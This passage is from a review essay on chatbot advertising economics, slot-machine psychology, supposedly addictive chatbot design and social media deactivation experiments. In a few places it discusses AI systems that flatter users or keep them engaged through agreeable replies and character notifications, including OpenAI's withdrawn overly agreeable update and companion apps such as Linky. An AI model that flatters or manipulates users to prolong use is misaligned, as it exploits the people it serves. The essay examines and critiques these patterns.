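Ji and colleagues give an example in which a moderate cap on ads is best, with δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and r = 0.18. Users' total benefit is 0.032 with no limit on ads, 0.042 with a complete ban, and 0.049 with a cap at 78 per cent of the maximum. A much stricter cap does worse than a ban, because most of the people who value quality least have already lost their ad-funded service, while everyone who still has ads bears some of the harm.

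This result has little bearing on the ads that ChatGPT shows now. A δ of 0.9 means that maximum advertising destroys nine-tenths of an answer's usefulness, which is hard to believe of a labelled box below the answer. Ji and colleagues' proof that introducing a slight limit on advertising helps users also covers only cases where δ is above 0.625. In the earlier case, where δ is 0.6, a slight limit makes users as a whole worse off, even though a complete ban would make them better off. A regulator would need to know how much harm ads do before choosing a limit, but nobody has measured δ for a real assistant.

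Cheaper computing benefits everyone in this model. The company raises quality, shows each user the same amount of advertising or less, and extends ad-free service to more people. It may still earn more from advertising in total, because the remaining ads appear in better conversations. In the 15-cent example, by contrast, cheaper computing gave the company more reason to prolong use, because the company could change the product's pull on its users rather than its quality.

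### When to show an ad

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, look at the same trade-off one question at a time. Each time a free user asks something, the company chooses whether to put an ad in the response. It shows the ad when

R × P + β × (V₁ − V₀) ≥ 0

R is the revenue from the ad if the user reads the response, and P is the probability that they do. V₁ is what the company expects to earn from this user later if it shows the ad now, V₀ is the same figure if it doesn't, and β is the weight it gives to future earnings. If an ad would bring in 2 cents today but reduce the present value of later earnings by 3 cents, the company leaves it out.

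In Zhang and colleagues' model, showing ads lowers the company's later earnings because ads make people more likely to leave, while good ad-free answers build the experience that eventually persuades them to subscribe. Ads can also raise later earnings, since people may subscribe to avoid them. The company shows more ads when they pay well, and fewer when users dislike them or when it cares more about the future. It also shows fewer ads when competitors are stronger, though this result follows partly from their assumption that competition doesn't shrink the long-term advantage of ad-free answers.

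In a simulation of the model with 300 users over 20 periods, the best policy earned 5.13 units when computing was expensive, compared with 3.62 for never showing ads and 1.36 for always showing them. When computing was cheap, the figures were 8.16, 7.30 and 1.36. Always showing ads earned the same amount both times because the simulation charges computing costs only to ad-free answers, and it earned the least even with that advantage.

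The main reason is that subscriptions are extremely valuable in the simulation. Nobody cancels, so the company counts each new subscriber as worth 20 periods of profit straight away. Under the best policy, between 43 and 95 per cent of users subscribed, depending on market conditions. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla cite a 2025 estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid, and a company whose free users seldom subscribe has much less to lose by showing them ads. The general rule still holds in an extension of the model that allows cancellations, so it is more useful than the simulation's numbers.

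### What these models assume about users

Neither model represents self-control problems. In Ji and colleagues' model, people know how much they value quality and choose the plan that is best for them. Nobody in the model can spend longer with the assistant than they would choose on reflection. If some people who gain access through ads then overuse the service, the model would still count them as better off.

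In Zhang and colleagues' model, users are more likely to read a response if it is attractive compared with the alternatives, and more likely to return as their experience builds up. The model does not distinguish between users who return because the assistant solved a problem and those who return because it flattered them. The company's incentive to retain users therefore seems to benefit them only if they stay for good reasons.

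The models of attention platforms by Ichihashi and Kim and by Kleinberg and colleagues do represent such problems. Their results could apply to a chatbot that can make its next reply harder to resist, but the models leave out computing costs. The work of Ji and colleagues can help answer who pays for an assistant and who loses when it starts showing ads, but not whether its design exploits anyone.

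### Will advertising change what assistants are for?

Ji and colleagues treat the harm that ads do to answers as fixed, so the company in their model can't choose to bias its assistant further. Critics of chatbot advertising worry that companies will make that choice. Zoë Hitzig, who spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned the week it began testing ads. In an essay for The New York Times, republished by DT Next, she wrote that users had created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", partly because they believed the chatbot had no hidden agenda. She worried that ad revenue would give OpenAI strong reasons to override its advertising principles later, though she expected the first ads to follow them and did not object to ads as such. She believes this happened at Facebook, which once promised users a vote on policy changes and then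 dropped the votes.

Hitzig's argument about incentives is stronger than her evidence about what OpenAI was already doing. She relied on reports that the company optimised for daily users, and her suggestion that it did so by making the model more flattering was an inference. As remedies, she proposed that businesses using AI to replace expensive work pay a surcharge to fund free access, that a board with binding powers control how conversations inform ads, or that a cooperative hold users' data on their behalf.

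The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights raised the concern that, although a label shows people which part of the screen is an ad, they can't check whether training has biased the answer above it towards a product. The centre also doubted that advertisers would be content with a separate box for long, because ChatGPT's main attraction is the conversation.

OpenAI defends ads by saying they let people who can't afford a subscription use a capable assistant. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, said the mission was not "for the benefit of humanity who can pay", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). The company says its advertising system is separate from the model and that the company ranks user trust above advertisers' interests and revenue, according to Communicate's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*. OpenAI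 also checks whether a conversation is suitable for advertising, and *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says these checks help keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable users. In March, OpenAI reported that its advertising test had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures.

Ads in ChatGPT began as boxes below answers and have already moved closer to the conversation. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September, announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad chat with an agent sponsored by a business. This doesn't break the promise that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers, but that promise may not cover the agent's answers. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual ad format that appears while ChatGPT creates an image.

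OpenAI's early ads have kept to its promises, but that can't settle this dispute, because Hitzig expected it too. Some of the promises also cost little to keep. A column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) noted that separate banner ads still work, and that Meta's advertising business survived after Apple made it harder to track people. The column argued that the promise not to optimise for time spent is harder to keep. The best evidence will come from cases where keeping a promise costs OpenAI money.

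One such case would be an update that brings more people back each day but users rate as less helpful or more flattering. OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update in 2025, before it had any advertising revenue to lose. Withdrawing another would count in its favour, while releasing one anyway would support Hitzig's argument. Another test is whether OpenAI keeps an ad-free plan. It has promised always to offer a way to avoid ads, but in Ji and colleagues' model, a company puts ads on every plan, including the most expensive, once the ads earn enough relative to the harm they do.

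Outsiders can test whether ads affect ChatGPT's answers by asking the same questions from free accounts with ads and from free accounts that have opted out. If the accounts with ads more often recommend advertisers' products or steer conversations towards buying something, OpenAI has not kept its promise of independent answers. But if OpenAI trains one model for everybody, advertising could change what that model is trained to do without creating any difference between the accounts. Researchers would then have to compare versions of ChatGPT over time, or compare it with an assistant that carries no ads, but in both cases the assistants would also differ in many other ways. An auditor with access to the company's A/B tests could see which measures OpenAI used to decide whether a change went ahead.

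## Gambling and habit research, and what carries over to feeds and chatbots

The economic models of attention platforms assume that a design can keep people longer than they would choose, but they don't explain how. Psychologists have studied this effect in slot machines for decades. Players lose money on average, most of them know it, and some keep playing until they have nothing left. Critics of feeds and chatbots often draw on this research, but some of its best-known findings are weaker than these critics suggest, and others depend on conditions that exist only in gambling.

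### Unpredictable rewards

On a variable-ratio schedule, a reward comes after an unpredictable number of actions. The psychologist B. F. Skinner made such schedules famous through his work with pigeons and rats. Slot machines use a similar schedule, called random-ratio, in which every spin has the same chance of winning regardless of earlier spins. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) explain in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* that a random-number generator runs through about a thousand values a second. The value it has reached when the player bets determines where the reels will stop, so the spinning doesn't affect the result.

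People persist on such a schedule partly because they learn little from each loss. If one spin in five wins, the chance of ten losses in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so a player has no reason to find such a run strange. If the machine had paid out on every spin, the player would notice the first failure. Pisklak and colleagues trained eight pigeons to peck for food on a one-in-five schedule and then stopped the food. Over five sessions without food, the birds averaged 613 pecks under one set of conditions and 784 under another.

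It is harder to keep people playing. In the version for humans, 296 students played a game in which each click cost 5 cents and had a one-in-five chance of paying 40 cents, an average profit of 3 cents a click. Even so, 118 of them stopped during the first 300 rounds, after which there were no more wins.

### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) built a simple slot machine to study the effects of near misses. On each round, either the player or the computer chose one of six icons, then a reel spun. The player won 50 pence if the chosen icon stopped on the centre line, which happened on one round in six. On two rounds in six, it stopped one place away. Forty volunteers rated how pleased they were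 with each result and how much they wanted to continue.

When players had chosen the icon themselves, they found near misses less pleasant than other losses but had a stronger desire to keep playing after them. When the computer had chosen, near misses did not increase that desire. Clark and colleagues suggest that players mistake a near miss for a sign of growing skill, as it would be when practising basketball free throws. They also scanned the brains of 15 other volunteers and found that near misses increased activity in the ventral striatum and the insula, two areas that also responded to wins.

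In this experiment, near misses came up as often as they would on a fair six-position reel, but manufacturers can make them more common. Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, describe "virtual reels", which give some positions more weight than others. Suppose a reel has 20 visible positions, one of them a jackpot symbol. On a fair reel, the symbol stops next to the line twice as often as on it. A manufacturer could instead have the machine draw a number from 1 to 60, with one number for the jackpot and eight for each position beside it, which would produce 16 near misses for every jackpot symbol on the line. Queensland in Australia has banned the deliberate design of near misses.

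It is less clear that near misses make people gamble for longer. Barton and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of near misses and disguised losses, and found good evidence that near misses cause physical arousal and make people say they want to continue. Pisklak and colleagues looked specifically at whether near misses prolong play and found the evidence inconsistent. One of the most cited experiments reported that people persisted most when 30 per cent of rounds were near misses, but later attempts to replicate it gave different results. In another experiment, a near miss came before every win during the first phase, so players had good reason to continue after seeing one.

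In Pisklak and colleagues' own experiment, 178 students kept playing after the wins had stopped. Those who had seen extra near misses did not play significantly longer than those who had seen extra losses of another kind. The evidence favoured no effect by only about 2.4 to one, and a follow-up with pigeons suggested that this type of test may be poor at detecting such effects. The 30 per cent figure still appears in papers such as the recent *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*.

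### Losses disguised as wins

Modern slot machines let people bet on many lines at once. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays the music and animations of a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, had 96 gamblers play two blocks of 200 spins on a realistic simulator, one with sound and one without. Each block contained 28 real wins, 28 losses disguised as wins and 144 ordinary losses, so the machine signalled a win twice as often as the player came out ahead. Afterwards the players estimated how many times they had won more than they bet. Their average estimate was 33 without sound and 36 with it.

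The disguise therefore only partly worked, since players would have answered 56 if they had taken every celebration for a win. The disguise also depends on a design choice that a manufacturer could reverse. When Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, gave disguised losses a negative sound instead, players' pauses afterwards became more like those after ordinary losses.

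### Speed and the machine zone

A lottery with two draws a week gives people days to think between bets. A slot machine that takes five seconds per spin allows 720 bets an hour, and one that takes three seconds allows 1,200. On the simulator that Dixon and colleagues used, players lost about one credit per spin on average, so the faster machine would cost them about 480 more credits an hour.

*The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) reviewed 11 studies and found that gamblers generally prefer faster games and find them more exciting. In one Danish experiment with two-second games, 60 per cent of 15 pathological gamblers kept playing until the researchers told them to stop, compared with 7 per cent of 15 others. But the largest study, of 779 gamblers in real venues, found no significant difference in time, bets or losses between machines with 3.5-second and 5-second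 games. Most of the evidence that speed has a causal effect comes from small laboratory studies.

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years in Las Vegas with machine gamblers and the people who design for them. In *Addiction by Design* (2012) she describes the "machine zone", a state in which players lose track of time, money and other people. Many of her interviewees played to stay in that state, and a big win could annoy them because it interrupted it. Designers reduced interruptions by replacing levers with buttons and coins with banknotes and printed tickets, and they made seats and screens more comfortable for long sessions. The industry measured the result as "time on device", which is effectively an engagement metric.

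Schüll's interviews explain how these features work together better than a laboratory study of one feature can, but she focused on people with serious problems, so her account doesn't show how common their experience is. Harris and Griffiths also cite experiments in which a forced five-second pause between bets removed the difference in persistence between problem gamblers and others. The pause may have given people time to think, or made the game duller.

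### Wanting and liking

People sometimes keep doing something they no longer enjoy. In 1993, the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed an explanation. In their theory, the brain has partly separate systems for wanting, the drive to seek an experience, and liking, the pleasure it gives. In their review *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) hold that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, drives wanting but not liking. They argue that repeated drug use makes the wanting system lastingly more sensitive in some vulnerable people, who then crave the drug more and more without enjoying it more.

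Experiments on rats helped to establish the distinction. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant circuits would not seek out food, but they still showed facial reactions of pleasure when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. In this theory, dopamine makes an animal want a reward rather than enjoy it, so popular accounts of dopamine as a "pleasure chemical" are mistaken.

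Players in the study by Clark and colleagues enjoyed near misses less but wanted to continue more after them, which looks like a small case of wanting without liking. But a rating after one spin doesn't show the lasting brain changes that the theory describes. Wanting in this technical sense can also be unconscious, so people may be unable to report it. Robinson and Berridge say it may play a role in behavioural addictions, though the strongest evidence still comes from research on drugs. A randomised trial has since tried to measure wanting and liking separately in chatbot users.

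### From slot machines to feeds

Feeds share some of these features. Each feature also relies on a recognisable weakness, such as present bias, loss aversion or social reciprocity. Loss aversion means minding the loss of something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Social reciprocity is the feeling that one ought to return other people's attention.

| Feature | How it prolongs or restarts use | Weakness it uses | Closest gambling mechanism |
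|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | New posts load before the user reaches an end | Missing stopping points | Rapid, continuous play |
| Autoplay | The next video starts unless the user acts | Present bias, missing stopping points | Rapid, continuous play |
| Notifications | A sound or badge signals a possible reward | Present bias, social reciprocity | Cues that precede a possible win |
| Likes | Approval arrives at irregular times and in irregular amounts | Social reciprocity | Unpredictable rewards |
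| Streaks | A count of consecutive days returns to zero after a missed day | Loss aversion | None |

*Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024), a review of earlier research, adds the practice of hiding the time on screen, as casinos famously do by leaving out clocks.

Of the kinds of phone use that people compare to slot machines, scrolling is the closest match, because each swipe has some chance of bringing up a good post and more swipes bring more good posts. Psychologists call this a variable-ratio schedule. Likes arrive while the user is away, so checking for them twice as often doesn't produce twice as many. This is closer to a variable-interval schedule, which in the laboratory usually produces slower, steadier responding than a variable-ratio schedule does.

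Neither streaks nor ordinary habits need unpredictable rewards. With a streak, the user knows exactly what tomorrow's visit will add and what they will lose by missing it. If someone opens the same app on the same bus every morning and usually finds something worth reading, being on the bus can eventually prompt them to open it. A reliable reward can build a strong habit, which matters for chatbots.

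Feeds have no obvious equivalent of a disguised loss, since users don't stake money on each post. The nearest thing may be a red badge that looks the same for a message from a friend as for a suggestion to follow a stranger. Such resemblances are worth testing in experiments, but they don't show how much any feature increases use.

### Chatbots, one feature at a time

The best-known attempt to extend the comparison to chatbots is *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces*, which M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon presented in 2025 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They examined eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Character.AI and Replika. According to Iyer's *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (2025), they identified four addictive patterns: unpredictable responses, the way text appears on the screen, notifications,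 and empathetic or agreeable replies.

Someone who asks a chatbot the same question twice will usually get two different answers, one of which may be better. Shen and Yoon compare this to the uncertain reward of a slot machine. But on the simulator that Dixon and colleagues used, 172 of every 200 spins lost money, and an assistant that failed that often would have few users. People return to a good assistant mostly because they expect it to work. When it fails, they can often correct it by giving more detail, whereas a gambler cannot improve the odds of the next spin.

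Pressing the regenerate button for another answer is more like pulling a slot machine's lever. The resemblance depends on how often an answer satisfies the user. If nine answers in ten are good enough, the user needs just over one attempt on average (1 ÷ 0.9). If the user wants a picture of a character with exactly the right expression and only one attempt in five succeeds, the average is five attempts, and success follows the same random schedule that Pisklak and colleagues used to train their pigeons. The gambling comparison therefore suits image generation and role-play better than spelling or spreadsheet formulas.

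Five of the eight products showed their answers word by word, and two more used a fade-in effect. Shen and Yoon liken these displays to the graphics on a slot machine, which signal a coming reward. Unlike a spinning reel, which gives the player nothing useful while it turns, these displays also have a practical purpose. Language models produce text piece by piece, so showing each piece as it arrives shortens the wait and lets the user stop a bad answer early.

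**Notifications.** A feed's notification usually reports something that another person has done. A companion app can send a message from the character without any such event, and a user who feels that the character is waiting may reply out of the same sense of reciprocity they would feel toward a person. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested five popular companion apps in November 2025. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, and both Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for turning notifications on. A general assistant that sends a message only when a requested report is ready doesn't use this sense of reciprocity.

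**Paid random rewards.** Rauh and colleagues found that Linky had slot-machine mini-games and let users spend in-app currency on random draws of cards, some rarer than others. All five apps in the study had such currencies, which make it harder for users to see how much real money they are spending. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users a daily reward for opening the app, and all three had levels for the user's "relationship" with a character. Some apps also sold generated content for in-app currency. If a user pays for each image and the quality varies, pressing the regenerate button risks money on an uncertain result, which it doesn't in a free assistant.

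The researchers used each app as a new customer would, so these findings show what the apps contained but not how it affected anyone. The card draws and mini-games are also add-ons that Linky could remove while keeping its conversations, and a company could add the same features to a calendar app.

Most chatbot use involves no money staked, and the stake is what does gamblers the most damage. A gambler who is $200 down may bet more to win it back, whereas someone whose chatbot has written three poor drafts has lost only some time. Many chatbot tasks also have a natural end, such as sending the letter the user wanted help writing. Even in an open-ended conversation, the chatbot normally waits for the user to type something, while autoplay continues unless the user stops it.

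That pause is a weaker stopping point when people are chatting for its own sake, because a conversation with a companion chatbot never has to reach a conclusion. Companies can add stopping points. For example, OpenAI introduced pop-up nudges for long sessions, according to 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots*.

### A reward that nearly always comes

The fourth of Shen and Yoon's patterns, empathy and agreement, hardly resembles a slot machine, because a user who wants comfort from a companion app will probably get it every time. In the clinical review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Vasiliu (2026) similarly contrasts the unpredictable feedback on social media with a chatbot's guaranteed and immediate response.

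*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a later paper by Shen, Yoon and colleagues, is consistent with this. Users connected their dependence with getting exactly what they wanted for very little effort. People can come to rely heavily on something because it works consistently, as many do with a car.

People who return to a chatbot because its good answers are unpredictable should keep using it for some time after it gets worse, since they are used to failure, whereas people who return because it works reliably should notice the decline quickly and either complain or leave. A company could check these predictions in its own records after a faulty update. The right remedy also depends on why people return, because making answers more consistent would weaken a slot-machine effect but could strengthen a habit that depends on reliability.

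### Inferred dopamine

Shen and Yoon examined interfaces and did not measure dopamine. They took the link to the brain from earlier research on gambling, social media and addiction. Vasiliu describes the "dopamine loop" in companion use as hypothesised and calls for neurocognitive studies. One experiment in that review used scalp electrodes to study how engaged people were while writing essays with ChatGPT, but this method can't detect dopamine release, and the experiment was not about reward.

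Brain scans of people using chatbots would provide limited evidence about addiction. The scanner that Clark and colleagues used tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of dopamine cell activity. They note that the same reward circuits respond to fruit juice and to gaining a good reputation. A similar response to a chatbot's reply would show that people find the reply rewarding, which their behaviour already suggests. To support a claim about addiction, researchers would need a more specific finding, such as a growing response to the app's notification sound in people who say they enjoy the app less.

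### AI or money in Bogotá

Behavioural economists can measure the strength of a reward by asking what people would give up for it. Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence*, did this with 420 frequent users of AI tools in Bogotá, Colombia. Most were university students, and ChatGPT was the most commonly used tool.

Participants made hypothetical choices between keeping their AI tools and taking money to go without them for one, two or four weeks. The offers rose from 10,000 Colombian pesos (about $2.41) to 100,000 pesos ($24.12), payable either immediately or after three months. The point at which someone switches from AI to money is the "crossover point", and a higher one should mean that AI is worth more to that person. The average crossover points, in pesos, were:

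| Time without AI | Money now | Money in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3,476 | 2,405 |
| 2 weeks | 2,381 | 2,119 |
| 4 weeks | 1,667 | 1,595 |

Every average in this study is below the lowest sum offered, which on the usual reading means that most participants took the money at the first opportunity. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* (Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan, 2026) cites the study as showing that AI had a higher reinforcing value than money "under certain conditions", but the figures don't support that.

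In two comparisons, the averages also move in the opposite direction from what one would expect. Going without AI for four weeks should be a bigger loss than going without it for one, and money in three months should be less tempting than money now. Robayo-Pinzon and colleagues suggest that people value AI mainly for its immediate usefulness, so a distant period without it matters less to them.

A simpler explanation may be that everyone scored either 0 or 10,000, which would match the published averages and standard deviations in all six cases. For one week without AI and immediate payment, that means 146 people scored 10,000 and 274 scored 0. The paper doesn't explain what a score of 0 means. If it means that someone took the first offer, about two-thirds would give up AI for a week for $2.41. But if 10,000 means that someone took the first offer, about two-thirds refused it, and the averages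 fall because fewer people accept a small sum for a longer sacrifice or a later payment. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about how much these users value AI.

The questionnaire results are easier to interpret. The average dependence score was about 64 on a scale from 32 to 160, which Robayo-Pinzon and colleagues consider low. Dependence scores were almost uncorrelated with crossover points (r = −0.05), so the two methods were not measuring the same thing. The study's method is useful, but its results can't show whether AI competes with money as a reward.

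### Is addictive design exploitation?

In *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (2021), the philosophers Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argue that social media companies wrong their users by addicting them, because this harms people without justification and in a way that demeans and exploits them. A cigarette brand sells every smoker the same product, whereas a platform adapts to each user's behaviour to hold that person's attention, so users help to make it more addictive to themselves. The company then profits from the attention of people who find it hard to leave, and the advertising model gives it a strong reason to continue.

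Part of this argument may apply more strongly to chatbots. A feed tracks which posts someone watches, but users may reveal to a companion app what they are ashamed of, and the app can use that in its next reply. However, the argument also depends on the company profiting from compulsive use, so it fits apps funded by ads or in-app purchases better than those that charge a flat subscription.

The usual objection is that this argument stretches the word "addiction". Most people who scroll for longer than they meant to have not lost control of their lives, and calling them addicts can trivialise the condition of people who have. The word is even harder to defend for chatbots, since neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognises a chatbot addiction. Isbulan and colleagues, who developed a scale to measure one, cite a review that found limited evidence for "ChatGPT addiction". Vasiliu warns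 clinicians against treating intensive but useful activity as an illness.

This reply weakens the claim about how badly users suffer, but much of the moral argument still holds. A company can exploit people without addicting them, even if each loses only an hour of sleep. Bhargava and Velasquez could therefore drop the word "addiction" and make a more modest case about overuse. They would have to give up the comparison with cigarettes and argue feature by feature. Linky's paid card draws would be an obvious place to start. An assistant that people use every day because it writes good letters would be much harder to condemn.

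## Field experiments on social media use

To find out how much social media use goes beyond what people would choose, researchers have to change how people use real apps and record what happens. Since 2018, economists have paid tens of thousands of people to stay off Facebook or Instagram, given others a way to limit their own screen time, and changed what people see in their feeds.

### Habit and self-control

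In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) set out to separate two reasons why someone might use an app a lot. One is habit, where using the app today makes the person want it more tomorrow. The other is a self-control problem, where the person uses it more today than they would have chosen in advance. Either can exist without the other. For example, someone who plays the piano every evening may have a strong habit and no wish to play less.

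In 2020 the three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through ads on Facebook and Instagram. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. The reduction partly persisted after the payments stopped, which is consistent with habit. The group spent 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

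To test for self-control problems, the researchers let a separately randomised group set daily limits on each app, starting the following day. When someone reached a limit, the app closed, and in most cases they could not reopen it straight away. People who can stop whenever they like have little use for such limits. Participants were not paid to use them, yet 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks.

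Habit makes a self-control problem worse, because each evening of overuse strengthens the desire to use the app again. In the researchers' model, past use builds up a stock of habit that fades over time:

next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1, and a larger stock makes people want to use the apps more. For a rough calculation, suppose that use rises linearly with the stock and that people ignore how today's use will affect tomorrow's. The falls of 56, 19 and 12 minutes then imply that ρ is about 0.29. If limits directly cut use by 22 minutes a day and stayed in place, the weakening habit would increase the reduction to about 42 minutes. The full model of Allcott and colleagues gives 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of all use, which they attribute to self-control problems.

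The assumption that people ignore their own habits is close to what the experiment found. The researchers told participants about the bonus three weeks before it began. Cutting down early would have made the bonus easier to earn, but the response was only 12 per cent of what the model predicts for people who plan ahead in this way. Participants did understand the habit, since they correctly predicted that they would use the apps less after the bonus ended.

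Participants also predicted their phone use fairly accurately. People in the control group underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. Most of them can foresee their overuse, so their difficulty seems to be in stopping.

The best available estimate of overuse is 31 per cent, but it depends on the setting. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms. The apps included web browsers, which people use for many things besides social media. Participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their stated ideal. A limit hidden in a settings menu would probably have reduced use less. However, the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted their sample to better match the American population, and under most of their alternative assumptions.

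### Overuse and the word "addiction"

Participants varied widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

The baseline survey suggests that a questionnaire can easily make people look addicted. More than 70 per cent of participants often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up. The researchers classed such behaviours as signs of moderate or severe addiction, and 84 per cent of participants had at least one moderate sign and 41 per cent at least one severe sign. Yet about 42 per cent did not want to change how much they used their phones, and only 19 per cent felt that their phones made their lives worse.

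Economists call something addictive when it combines habit with a self-control problem. A person who scrolls for 15 minutes longer than planned every night fits that definition. The clinical criteria for a behavioural addiction are much stricter, and the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction. The 31 per cent is a share of minutes, not the share of users who are addicts, and many of those minutes are spent by people whose lives are otherwise in order.

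People can overuse social media and still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost 254 million American users a total of about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to American users.

### What happens to people who leave

To study Facebook's effects, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to give it up for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. People who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views, and reported slightly higher wellbeing. After the experiment they used Facebook less than before and placed a lower monetary value on it, which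 fits later evidence that social media use is habit-forming.

A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who each spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five more weeks away.

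Before and after, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to a score better than 52.4 per cent of people's. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 standard deviations, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. The 2018 experiment and the experiment that offered a bonus for reducing screen time had each found an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations on a broader measure of wellbeing.

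Phone records from some participants help explain why the effects were so small. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones overall. People who left Instagram spent just as long on their phones as before, because they used other apps instead. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, and it provides little evidence about the effects of reducing total screen time.

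### How much harm is there to explain?

People who doubt that social media does much harm to mental health can cite these results. The largest experiment so far found an improvement that an individual would struggle to notice. Heavy users often report worse mental health in surveys, but people who already feel low may spend more time on their phones. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard survey methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. That should lower confidence in the hundreds of studies that report only a correlation.

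The average may also understate the problem for some people. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any other age and gender group in that sample. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated. The average gains look less trivial next to those from psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness training, which improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Leaving Facebook gave about 22 per cent of that benefit, and leaving Instagram about 15 per cent.

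These experiments don't support firm conclusions about children, because all the participants were adults. They may also miss the people most attached to the platforms. Fewer than 1% of the people invited to the 2020 experiment completed it, and anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave could not take part. Heavier users did not benefit more from leaving than lighter users, which is some evidence against the idea that harm simply grows with time spent.

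Still, an effect of this size is hard to reconcile with the claim that these platforms make most adult users seriously unhappy. The evidence that overuse is widespread is much stronger.

### Staying because everyone else does

In these experiments, each participant left the platform while their friends stayed. Someone who gives up Instagram alone escapes its annoyances but also misses party invitations, and that loss may hide a benefit that would appear if everyone left together.

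Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to measure that benefit with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked each student how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The researchers would later draw an offer at random, and a student could take it only if it was at least as high as the sum they had named. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, because asking for too much risked losing a good offer.

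The students then priced two other situations. In one, the researchers had also asked the other participating students at their university to leave, in return for money. In the other, the student chose whether all the participants, themselves included, would leave together. The average answers from users of each platform were:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
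| Payment needed when others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave together | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user, in other words, wanted $55 to quit and would have paid $24 to get rid of the app. Both can be true if being the only person without TikTok is much worse than living in a place where nobody has it. In the researchers' framework,

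value of using the app = value of the app existing − value of being left out

For TikTok this gives 55 = −24 − (−79), so the average user would be $79 worse off if left out for four weeks. The equivalent loss for Instagram is $53. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product they wish did not exist.

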